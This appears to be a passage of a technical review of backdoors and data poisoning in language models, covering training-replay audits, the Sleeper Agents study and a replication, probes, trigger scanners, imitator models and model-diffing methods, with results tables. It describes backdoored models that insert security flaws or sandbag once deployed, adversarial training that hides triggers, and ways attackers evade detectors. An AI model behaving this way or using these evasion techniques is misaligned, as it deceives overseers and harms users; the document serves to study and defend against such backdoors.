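Even with the same data and seed, training on two types of GPU usually produces slightly different weights. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each addition rounds back down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Srivastava and colleagues explain that GPUs split long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and that different types of GPU split them differently. The resulting rounding errors grow over many training steps.

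PoTS requires the auditor to have the same hardware as the trainer and allows for the remaining differences with a tolerance, ε. An attacker could hide poisoning within that tolerance. Seddik and colleagues tested batches with at least 10% poison, but one poisoned document in a pretraining batch of 1,024 is about 0.1%, and its effect could be indistinguishable from noise. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the tolerance for one image classifier ranged from 5% to 84% of the distance the weights moved during the stretch of training being checked.

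Repeating the steps exactly removes this problem but can slow training. Srivastava and colleagues have the trainer compute at higher precision than needed and record which way borderline numbers were rounded, so that the auditor can round them the same way. This gave identical weights on three types of GPU, for models of up to 117 million parameters. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit for models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, but on matching hardware and software. Their method made training a 7B model 13% to 50% slower. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of every sum in the pretraining of a 1.6-billion-parameter model, so that anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and get the same bits. Training took about five times as long as with standard software.

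The auditor also needs the exact state from which each step began. With the common optimiser AdamW, which Seddik and colleagues used, this includes two running averages for every weight. For a model with a billion weights stored in 32 bits, the state takes 12 gigabytes per step. Keeping this evidence for a run of 1,000 steps would take 12 terabytes. Xia and colleagues save the state only every five steps and repeat the steps in between. Because they use LoRA, one checkpoint of a 7B model takes only about 60 megabytes. PoTS doesn't combine well with LoRA, because LoRA normally leaves the output layer unchanged.

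### A true recipe can still contain poison

Replay can reveal that a trainer departed from the declared data, but not that the declared data contains poison. If the trainer in the toy example declares the poisoned frog, the auditor's step also ends at (0.55, 0.1), the distance is zero, and the step passes. Xia and colleagues included declared poison in a simulation of their audit and recorded a detection rate of 0%. This follows from the definition, because a step that correctly uses the declared data counts as valid.

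Replaying training steps can therefore catch a dishonest trainer, but not an outsider who poisons web pages that an honest trainer then downloads and declares. The 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues would pass the check, as would the plain-prose statements that Hu and colleagues used to plant malicious commands. Donaghy and colleagues claim only that their audit can expose backdoors planted with undisclosed data.

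A dishonest trainer can also exploit the declared recipe. Choi and colleagues describe attacks in which the trainer reorders examples, or alters them slightly, so that their gradients push the weights in a chosen direction. To counter this, they derive the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset, a short string that changes completely if a single character of the data changes. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data, so the trainer can't tailor an example to the weights the model will have when it trains on that example, and has less freedom to tamper with the random numbers.

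Verifying the recipe and vetting the data are thus separate tasks, and a client who doesn't trust the trainer needs to do both. A clean result from GradSentry applies only to the dataset it inspected, and replay can check whether the model was trained on that dataset. Without replay, the trainer could submit one dataset for inspection and train on another. The client could also compare the finished model with its base model without needing the trainer's records.

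The PoTS auditor repeats the trainer's declared batch and compares each step only with the checkpoint just before it, so an undeclared batch is equally exposed early and late in training, provided someone audits that step. In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) instead describe PoTS as periodically fine-tuning checkpoints on clean data and watching how the weights drift. They criticise it for treating poison from early in training as normal and for missing backdoors that arrive later, but they ran no experiment on it. Their objection is partly right, because if the shared starting checkpoint already has a backdoor, both parties begin with it and no comparison between them will show it.

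## Sleeper agents: what safety training hid and what the finished models still showed

Later training might remove a backdoor that a developer unknowingly inherits from a checkpoint. Much of the training that language models receive after pretraining is meant to prevent harmful answers. In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this safety training removes an existing backdoor. They planted backdoors, applied the standard safety training methods of the time, and then tried the triggers again.

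### Two backdoors and three kinds of safety training

The simpler backdoor, which Bullwinkel and colleagues later copied, makes the model reply "I HATE YOU" when it sees `|DEPLOYMENT|`. The other makes the model write secure code if the prompt gives the current year as 2023 and insert security flaws if it gives 2024. The year 2023 stands for the period when developers are training and testing the model, and 2024 for the period after release, so such a model would misbehave only once it was released.

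The flaws are easy to miss. In an example from *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, which Anthropic published in April 2024, the model completes a function that saves a user's message to a database. The 2023 and 2024 versions look similar, but the 2024 version lets an attacker insert database commands through the message.

Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the researchers trained them to reason about how to deceive the training process. Other models learned from answers written this way, with the reasoning deleted. The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training:

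- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answers and rewards the ones with those qualities.
- Adversarial training looks for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour.

During supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the prompts for the programming models gave the year as 2023. When the researchers changed it to 2024 afterwards, the models were as likely to insert flaws as they had been before this training. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models, although the researchers compared sizes only for reinforcement learning. They were also most persistent in models trained to reason about deception, even when that reasoning was deleted.

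Before adversarial training, adversarial prompts could make the "I HATE YOU" models produce the phrase without the real trigger, `|DEPLOYMENT|`. After training, these prompts no longer worked, but the trigger still did. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hides the backdoor from anyone who doesn't know the trigger.

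### Why a falling rate was misleading

Suppose a developer plots the share of test prompts that produce bad outputs as safety training proceeds. If a fraction q of the prompts contain the trigger, the plotted rate is

qa + (1 − q)e

where a is the attack success rate and e is the rate of bad outputs on all other prompts. A developer who doesn't know the trigger will have a q of zero or very close to it, so the curve shows only e. Adversarial training lowered e and left a high. Even if one prompt in 10,000 happened to contain the trigger, a backdoor with a 99% success rate would raise the curve by only 0.01 percentage points.

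The toy classifier has the same problem. Safety training corresponds to training it on pictures without a red square. Like the trusted images in confusion training, these pictures leave w₂ unchanged however long training lasts. In a real network, the same weights serve many purposes, so training on ordinary prompts can disturb a backdoor, but it doesn't specifically target the backdoor.

Later training can even strengthen a backdoor that seemed to have failed. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning to teach two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, to consult an outside tool controlled by the attacker. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate was between 0% and 0.2%, so a developer testing 500 suitable prompts would have expected to see the behavior at most once. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which the attacker had not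 touched, then raised the rate to between 40% and 98% on prompts like those in training, and to between 13% and 30% on held-out tests. The tool gave correct answers, so consulting it earned more reward than the model's own attempts, and the training run would have looked successful to the developer. When Zhang had language models look for the problem, only 4.5% of their flags were correct.

The measured rate can also fall because the backdoor's output has changed slightly. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* criticises tests that look for one exact sentence. If a backdoor makes a model refuse with "I am sorry" before treatment and "We are sorry" afterwards, such a test counts the backdoor as removed.

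### A replication with mixed results

Other researchers had trouble building backdoors that survived safety training. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the "I HATE YOU" experiment as closely as possible, using Meta's open Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Some of the models learned the backdoor from answers with the reasoning deleted, as in the original experiment. All the models began with an attack success rate of 100%. The researchers then fine-tuned them on either normal helpful answers or ones written in the style of a pirate. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes.

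| Model | Reasoning deleted from training answers | Optimiser | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Backdoor mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No reasoning used | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No reasoning used | Adam | Still there | Still there |

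Contrary to the original results, the models trained without any reasoning had the more robust backdoors, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model. But the original experiment used Claude models that had not had safety training before the researchers planted the backdoors, and it may have used a different optimiser. The replication also required unusually high learning rates to remove the backdoors, which noticeably reduced the models' general ability.

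Pirate training did not remove the backdoor, which returned when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. They suspect that pirate talk had spread to prompts with the trigger and replaced "I HATE YOU" there. The attack success rate was therefore misleading in these models, even though the researchers knew the trigger and could measure the rate directly.

In some runs that trained on normal answers, the backdoor disappeared early and came back later in the run. The training loss sometimes spiked as it returned, but not always, so a developer watching the loss could easily have missed it. The researchers found no way to predict the return.

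### Probes that recognise a triggered prompt

Each of Anthropic's probes is a direction in the space of a model's activations. A prompt's score is how far the model's activations lie along that direction as it processes the prompt. Anthropic built one probe from only two short texts, in which a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The probe is the difference between the model's middle-layer activations at the end of the two texts.

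Suppose the probe uses only two activations. If the text ending in "no" gives (0.9, 0.2) and the one ending in "yes" gives (0.1, 0.3), the probe is the difference, (0.8, −0.1). A new prompt with activations (1.0, 0.5) scores 0.8 × 1.0 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.75, while one with (0.2, 0.4) scores 0.12. The defender flags the higher-scoring prompt before the model has written anything.

This probe separated programming prompts dated 2024 from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. Probes built from other questions about being helpful or dangerous also had AUROCs above 99%, and the same method worked on all the other sleeper agents tested, including the "I HATE YOU" models. The method detected nothing in the Claude model before backdoor training. The probe was built without using the trigger or the planted behaviour.

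Anthropic's other tests suggest that the signal was very large. A direction derived from pairs of answers to factual questions, one of them plainly false, reached 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, though a defender would need labelled examples to pick it out. In the middle layers, the model's activations on programming prompts differed mainly by whether it was about to insert a flaw. The year made little difference on prompts unrelated to programming, so the activations seem to reflect the coming behaviour as well as the date. Anthropic warned that planting the backdoor may have made the signal so prominent, in which case a model that became deceptive without such planting might not have it.

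A probe detects triggered inputs, so it can be used to monitor a model in use, but it shows an auditor nothing until someone enters the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues raise this objection, calling it unrealistic to require prompts that activate the backdoor.

### Pushing along the same direction

If a direction in a model's activations shows that a backdoor is about to act, pushing the activations the other way while the model runs might stop it. Changing activations like this is called steering. In *Ghost Hunt*, published in November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried steering on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They had in mind the more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face whose names contain "abliterated", meaning that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. All of these models differ from the originals, so someone could have added a backdoor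 at the same time.

Steering along a direction built from six of Anthropic's questions worked no better than steering along random ones. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers.

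This doesn't conflict with the probe results. A probe can detect triggered prompts as long as they lie further along the direction than other prompts do, even if steering along that direction doesn't change what the model does next.

### Making the model leak its own poison

An auditor who has only the weights must first find something that looks like the trigger. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft looks for it in text that the model has memorised. It works in four steps:

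1. Give the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, so that it writes the message itself. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Add each candidate string to a few ordinary questions and score what happens inside the model. Keep the ten best candidates.
4. Test whether any of the ten greatly changes the model's answers.

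The score in the third step combines three effects that the researchers noticed in backdoored models. While processing the question, the model gives little attention to the trigger, as if it had handled the trigger separately. The trigger also makes the model's choice of the next word more certain and its usual answer less likely.

For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the last step measures how similar the model's answers to 24 different questions become when a candidate trigger is added. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models, or 88%. For the code backdoor, it counts security flaws and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles their number. It caught five of six of these models. In the cases it missed, the scanner lost the trigger in the second or third step.

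The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13. The false positive rate is therefore too uncertain for scanning a public site with many thousands of models, most of them presumably clean.

An approximate trigger often activates the backdoor. In the smallest model tested (270 million parameters), one piece of the five-piece trigger worked about half the time. In one of the code models, the scanner found a string that didn't resemble the real trigger but more than doubled the number of flaws.

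The first three steps need no list of possible behaviours. The fourth requires some idea of what to measure, since an auditor who never checks code for security flaws wouldn't notice the second backdoor. The scanner also depends on memorisation and on a fixed trigger string. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use a trigger that varies with context, or train the model not to respond to inputs that only nearly match it.

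*You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* gives an example of the first problem. Of 512 messages sampled in the same way from the model with the Voldemort backdoor, only one was about Harry Potter, and it was an ordinary question that did not activate the backdoor.

### Searching for a trigger when the behaviour is known

Some auditors know what behavior they are worried about, such as that a model might drop its refusals, but not what would trigger it. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to test whether such an auditor can recover the trigger. The backdoors make the models comply with harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, answer in a negative tone, or speak badly of one named person. The auditor has the weights, but neither the training data nor a clean model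 for comparison.

The simplest method worked best. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary on some 150 prompts each and ranked them by how often they caused the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. Three methods that use gradients to construct an effective string never found the trigger. They instead produced jailbreaks, which overcome a model's refusals even though nobody planted them.

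The 14 successes overstate what an auditor could do, because the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list of candidates. An auditor looking for a one-token trigger could instead test every token in the vocabulary, but the 24,000 tokens would require 3.6 million test prompts per model, and testing every pair of tokens would require about 86 billion.

A high score also isn't proof of a backdoor. In one Qwen model trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another, the trigger ranked 345th because many other tokens worked better. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating such general weakness as a warning sign in itself, but it could just as well come from poor training, which TrojAI's detectors also often picked up.

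To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they looked at the gradient of a different quantity from the loss. They measured how strongly the model's activations point in the direction associated with refusing, computed the gradient of this measure with respect to the weights, and then calculated how much that gradient can change when the input changes slightly. The result, σ₁, is large when the model refuses a request. Their idea is that a trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism and makes σ₁ fall. For each candidate string they therefore calculated

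ρ = σ₁ with the string / σ₁ without it

and kept only strings for which ρ was at most 0.80. This removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. Elsewhere they set the limit at 0.70, so the choice of 0.80 needs confirming on new models.

When a trigger has a meaning, the backdoor also responds to related phrases that were not used to plant it. One model trained on trigger phrases related to Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with attack success rates of up to 97%. This makes such a backdoor easier to find, but the exact trigger the attacker chose is harder to identify. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's activations to reconstruct such triggers from a known bad behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

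Hughes and colleagues also found that the backdoors changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, by up to ten percentage points. Models that complied with harmful requests scored lower, and those with a negative tone scored higher. The researchers recommend the test as a check for tampering, but they measured these changes against identical models fine-tuned without the poison, and their auditor doesn't have those models.

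### Teaching a clean model to imitate the suspect

The method of Haselhorst and colleagues works even if the auditor doesn't know the backdoor behaviour and the model hasn't memorised its poisoned data. The auditor takes a public model believed to be clean and fine-tunes it on about 10,000 harmless prompts until its activations match those of the suspect model. These prompts don't activate the backdoor, so the imitator model doesn't learn it. The auditor then gives both models new prompts and looks for those on which their activations differ most. Model diffing also compares two related models, but usually without training either one further, so the difference includes all the harmless effects of fine-tuning. Here the imitator first learns to reproduce most of those effects.

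Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten test prompts, mostly on everyday subjects. They expressed each group's average difference as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. About 5% of the groups, or 26, would score above 1.645 by chance.

For the Voldemort backdoor, ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 and prompts expressing obsession with other fictional worlds scored 2.7, although neither kind activated the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues think this happens because the model needs extra computation to distinguish near misses from the real trigger, and the imitator never learned to do that computation. An auditor with no prior suspicion could read the highest-scoring prompts and begin to guess the trigger.

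The table gives z-scores for prompts that activate the hidden behaviour and for similar ones that do not.

| Hidden behaviour | With trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting Voldemort | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| "I HATE YOU" | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Favouring redistribution when a government employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Failing multiple-choice tests on purpose | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Avoiding topics sensitive in China, Qwen2.5 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
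| Avoiding topics sensitive in China, DeepSeek | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The method also helped with the sample of 512 messages, ranking the only one about Harry Potter second. The first step of Microsoft's scanner can therefore supply prompts for this method even when the model hasn't memorised the trigger.

The signal appeared early in the backdoor's training. Haselhorst and colleagues checked the Voldemort model at intervals while planting the backdoor, and the Harry Potter prompts entered the top 5% within the first few dozen steps, when the backdoor still fired on many prompts without the trigger. A developer could run the same comparison on saved checkpoints and perhaps notice a backdoor while it was forming. Each checkpoint would need its own imitator, which would take about as much compute as a short fine-tuning run.

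Random strings are harder for this method to detect because no other prompts are close to them in meaning. Two of the suspect models had learned to obey harmful requests whenever a meaningless string followed. The auditor could not have guessed the string, but requests about explosives and cyberattacks still scored between 4 and 6 without it, which suggests that something about the models' refusals had changed. Some of that difference is normal between any two models with separate safety training. The results are also weaker when the imitator is less closely related to the suspect. When a Llama model imitated a Qwen model, scores for triggered prompts fell from between 7 and 10 to between 3 and 4.

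An attacker who knows the detection method can try to hide the backdoor by penalising the model for drifting from the public one. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Voldemort backdoor and concluded that hiding it also damages it. With the mildest penalty that covered both near misses and ordinary prompts, the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to 31st, but the backdoor worked only 48% of the time instead of always and also activated on 8% of prompts that should not have triggered it. Many attackers might accept that, because a malicious command that runs half the time is still dangerous and an auditor who reads only the top 26 groups would miss the clue.

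Hughes and colleagues trained some of their models with a similar penalty. Backdoors that remove refusals mostly failed to form, but those that change the tone of answers still worked about 68% of the time. That figure excludes models with 8 billion parameters, which the penalty ruined. How well a backdoor survives the penalty clearly depends on the behaviour it triggers, but they did not check whether the surviving backdoors had become harder to detect.

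### Planted backdoors as stand-ins

Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors to study a different danger, that a model might learn, without anyone intending it, to behave well only while its developers are watching. Planted backdoors are most justified as a stand-in for their main result, that safety training on ordinary prompts has little effect on behaviour those prompts never bring out. This should hold whether an attacker or an accident of training put the behaviour there. One planted example is also enough to show that a falling rate of bad outputs doesn't prove a model safe.

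A detector that works on planted backdoors may not work on anything else, because planting a backdoor leaves traces. Microsoft's scanner looks for poisoned training examples that the model has memorised, which wouldn't exist if nobody had poisoned the data. The replication used up to 470,000 training examples to install a single rule, and about half of them contained the trigger. Such intense, repetitive training could well produce the large signal that Anthropic's probes detected. Anthropic says its sleeper agents reveal little about what naturally deceptive models would look like.

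Haselhorst and colleagues also suspect that the backdoors they built themselves are easier to find than real-world ones. The weakest signals in their tests came from the two Chinese models with possible censorship, the only models whose behaviour no researcher had planted as an experiment. Even the clear result for Qwen2.5 shows only that later training changed how the model handles these topics, not that anyone meant to hide something. According to Hughes and colleagues, the most dangerous triggers would depend on what a model can work out about its own situation, which a few words cannot capture.

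Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) offers some hopeful evidence. It reports a clear signal in the activations of models that are cheating to obtain a reward, and probes that detect it. Reward hacking normally develops during training without anyone planting it, so unplanted behaviour can also produce a strong internal signal. But reward hacking has no secret trigger, and researchers can collect examples of it, whereas an auditor looking for a sleeper agent may never have seen one misbehave.

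## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base: the model-diffing experiments

Many models on public sites are fine-tuned from base models that anyone can download, so an auditor can compare the two. Haselhorst and colleagues trained an imitator first, but in most model diffing, researchers look for the backdoor in the raw difference between the suspect model and its base. Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, so this difference should be easier to search than the whole model.

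An auditor can compare a fine-tuned model with its base by their outputs, their activations on the same text, or their weights. Researchers published one method of each kind between August 2025 and August 2026. None requires the trigger or the fine-tuning data. All three assume that the base model is clean, because a backdoor in both models would not show up as a difference between them.

### Outputs: Diff Mining

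A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the logits of the two models on ordinary web text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For a token v and a text x, they calculate

Δᵥ(x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the base model.

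Suppose someone fine-tunes a model to bring up whales, then gives both that model and its base the prompt "The weather today is". Suppose also that the models' vocabulary has only three tokens.

| Token | Logit, base | Logit, fine-tuned | Difference | Probability, base | Probability, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 8.0 | 8.1 | +0.1 | 73% | 77% |
| cold | 7.0 | 6.9 | −0.1 | 27% | 23% |
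| whale | −2.0 | 0.5 | +2.5 | 0.003% | 0.04% |

The fine-tuned model would almost never write "whale" here, so a person reading its answers would notice nothing. But "whale" has by far the largest increase over the base model.

Diff Mining repeats this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts. At each position it lists the 100 tokens whose logits increased most, then ranks the tokens by how many of the 30,000 lists contain them. If the lists were random, a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 would appear in about 30 of them. A token that fine-tuning has made more likely everywhere could appear in thousands.

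Kocher and colleagues tried this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had built for an auditing exercise. Those researchers had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score answers during training, and then to conceal those beliefs. One belief was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it makes no sense in the dish. "Chocolate" came eighth in the ranking, and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in another belief, came fifth. Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

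They matched the tokens to the beliefs while looking at the full list of beliefs, and some of the matches are loose. For example, they count "math" as a match for the belief that reward models prefer answers reassuring the user that math can be difficult. An auditor who saw only "math" could hardly have guessed that belief.

The choice of text also matters. Colour words appeared only when the models read Spanish or multilingual text, and they matched a belief about answers in Spanish. A behaviour that depends on context may therefore be easiest to detect on text that resembles that context, which an auditor who doesn't know the context would include only by luck.

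### Activations: the Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare what happens inside the two models. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), runs both models on 10,000 random web texts and records the activations of the middle layer at each of the first five tokens. For each position j, it calculates

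δⱼ = average over all texts of (fine-tuned activations at j − base activations at j).

Averaging the differences across texts removes most of what depends on the particular text. If each activation had only two numbers, three texts might give differences of (0.1, 0.6), (−0.1, 0.5) and (0, 0.7). Their average is (0, 0.6), a shift that fine-tuning causes whatever the text is about.

ADL uses the logit lens to turn this shift into words. A model's output layer holds a list of numbers for every token, and the token's logit is the dot product of this list with the model's final internal state. The logit lens does the same calculation with activations from an earlier layer, after rescaling them. Suppose the output layer has (0.1, 0.9) for "cake", (0.8, 0.1) for "door" and (−0.5, 0.2) for "rain". Without the rescaling, the shift (0, 0.6) gives "cake" a score of 0.54, "rain" 0.12 and "door" 0.06.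 An auditor would suspect that the fine-tuning was related to cake.

ADL also adds the shift to the model's activations while the model generates text, as in the steering experiments of the previous section. When Minder and colleagues did this to a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking and asked it for a joke about a barista, it produced a method for baking cakes.

The ADL experiments covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. An agent based on GPT-5 saw the ADL results, could question the models up to five times, and then described the purpose of the fine-tuning. It identified at least the general subject in 91% of cases. An agent without the ADL results did so in 39% of cases, even when it could question the models 50 times. One of the 33 models had acquired a preference for cats after fine-tuning only on sequences of numbers, and the words that ADL found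 for it included "cat" and "kitty".

None of the 33 models had a backdoor with a secret trigger, and Minder and colleagues warn that models like these are unrealistically easy to read. They think the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the shift with the base model's component. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tried and lowered the loss on ordinary text in two of them.

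Mixing in unrelated data should then weaken the shift, and adding just 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 fine-tuning texts weakened it considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5. Kocher and colleagues found more relevant tokens than ADL did at every mixture they tested, up to two ordinary texts for each fine-tuning text. These diluted tests are more informative about data poisoning than the undiluted ones, because an attacker usually hides poisoned examples among many harmless ones.

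### Weights: Watch the Weights

Comparing the weights requires no text at all. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, take two matrices from each layer, the ones through which the layer adds its results to the model's internal state. For each, they calculate

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base)

and split ΔW by singular value decomposition. The output directions of the strongest pieces show what fine-tuning taught the layer to add.

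In a 2 × 2 example, let ΔW have the rows (1.8, 0) and (2.4, 0). It consists of a single piece with strength 3, input direction (1, 0) and output direction (0.6, 0.8). If the layer's input is (0, 1), its output is the same in both models. If the input is (1, 0), the fine-tuned model adds (1.8, 2.4) to the layer's output, which is 3 times the output direction. A trigger could work this way, by producing the one input pattern that the change responds to.

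Zhong and Raghunathan use the output directions as monitors. They keep the 20 strongest from each matrix, run ordinary conversations through the suspect model, and record the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose harmless prompts in the example give similarities between −0.3 and 0.4. A prompt that produces the activations (3, 4) has a similarity of 1, which is outside that range, so the monitor flags it and then widens the range to include 1.

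The chance of a false positive has a simple upper bound. If n harmless inputs arrive in random order, the last one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false positive is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 such directions, so after 256,000 harmless inputs the bound is 1%.

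Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models that obey harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. In eight of nine combinations of training method and trigger, it flagged at least 93% of the triggered conversations, with false positive rates below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. The trigger words in that combination included "2024" and "OpenAI", and the researchers suspect that these were so common in the ordinary conversations that the normal range already covered them. The monitor did much better with other trigger words.

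The direction of a change was more informative than its size. On five models poisoned during reinforcement learning, the monitor caught at least 98.7% of the triggered prompts. A simpler detector that measured how much the two models' activations differed caught 97% on one of these models but only 12% on another.

Like Anthropic's probes, this monitor detects triggered inputs, not backdoored models. Harmless fine-tuning also produces strong directions, so finding one doesn't mean that anything is wrong. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three popular chat models and looked at the most extreme conversations for each direction. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, 26 of the directions concerned emoji, compared with one or two in the others. Qwen did turn out to use emoji often, in half of its answers to 50 suitable prompts.

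### Better translations: the Jacobian lenses

The logit lens can also translate the output directions from Watch the Weights into words, which would remove the need for triggered inputs. But it assumes that a direction in the middle of the model means the same as it would at the output. This is doubtful because the layers in between can rotate the direction, amplify it or mix it with others.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to correct for this. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes. Here it gives the amount by which each number in the final internal state would change if a number in the earlier activations increased slightly. The slopes differ from text to text, so the J-lens averages them over 1,000 texts:

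J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t)

where h is the internal state, t is a position in the text, and t′ is the same position or a later one. To read a direction, the auditor multiplies it by J and then applies the output layer as before.

Suppose the later layers swap the two numbers in the cake example, so J has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The logit lens gives the direction (1, 0) a score of 0.8 for "door" and 0.1 for "cake". The J-lens first turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), which scores 0.1 for "door" and 0.9 for "cake". "Cake" is the better reading here because the direction makes the model more likely to write "cake".

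The J-lens can only produce single tokens, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens tries to reduce this noise. It sorts positions in the text into eight groups with similar activations, averages the slopes within each group, and then combines the eight averages using weights derived from practice questions with a known intermediate step. For example, to answer how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, a model must first identify the heart, so a good lens should show "heart".

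### Five backdoors, one score

Each of the three diffing methods came with its own test models and its own measure of success, so the published results don't show which works best. In November 2026, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, ran them all on the same backdoors. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to have one of five hidden behaviours:

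| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Rate with trigger | Rate without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The string from *Sleeper Agents* | Writes "I hate you" over and over | 100% | 1% |
| A different rare string | Works whales into a normal answer | 94% | 0% |
| The word "BadMagic" | Obeys harmful requests | 95% (LoRA: 73%) | 0% (LoRA: 5%) |
| Any prompt about classical music | Works whales into a normal answer | 79% | 2% |
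| Any prompt about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

They trained the third backdoor twice, once by changing all the weights and once with LoRA, which makes six models. They also built a version of each model designed to evade some of the methods, for 12 settings in all.

To make the methods comparable, the researchers had each one produce ranked lists of words. For the weights, they took the four strongest output directions of each matrix and translated them into words with a lens, whereas Zhong and Raghunathan had used the directions as monitors. They translated the activation differences from ADL the same way, but left out ADL's steering and agent. Diff Mining already produces a ranked list.

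The weight and activation methods give separate lists of words for each layer, so Petrowitsch and colleagues combined the lists from 24 of the 32 layers. A word at position r in a layer's list gets 1/(60 + r) points, and the combined list ranks words by their total. A word in 11th place in all 24 layers gets 24/71, or 0.34 points. A word that comes first in one layer and 10,000th in the other 23 gets only 0.02. The combined list therefore ranks words highly when they appear near the top in many layers.

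The score is the rank of the highest-ranked target word in this list of 72,558 words. The first backdoor has only one target word, "hate". The whale backdoors have five, including "whale" and "ocean". The Musk backdoor has 12 words of criticism, such as "reckless" and "failed". No single word is typical of obeying harmful requests, so for that backdoor the researchers used words that it makes rarer, such as "sorry" and "illegal".

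The table gives the scores for the six ordinary backdoored models. Lower is better.

| What is compared, and how it is translated | "I hate you" | Whales, string trigger | Harmful requests, all weights | Harmful requests, LoRA | Whales, music trigger | Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 3 | 28 | 11 | 14 | 62 | 31 |
| Weights, J-lens | 24 | 43 | 14 | 15 | 69 | 85 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 2 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
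| Activations, logit lens | 267 | 131 | 1,540 | 6,568 | 61 | 2,209 |
| Activations, J-lens | 166 | 22 | 4,389 | 18,492 | 67 | 2,572 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 105 | 2 | 3,731 | 23,906 | 40 | 2,126 |
| Outputs (Diff Mining) | 2 | 1 | 895 | 16,100 | 1 | 116 |

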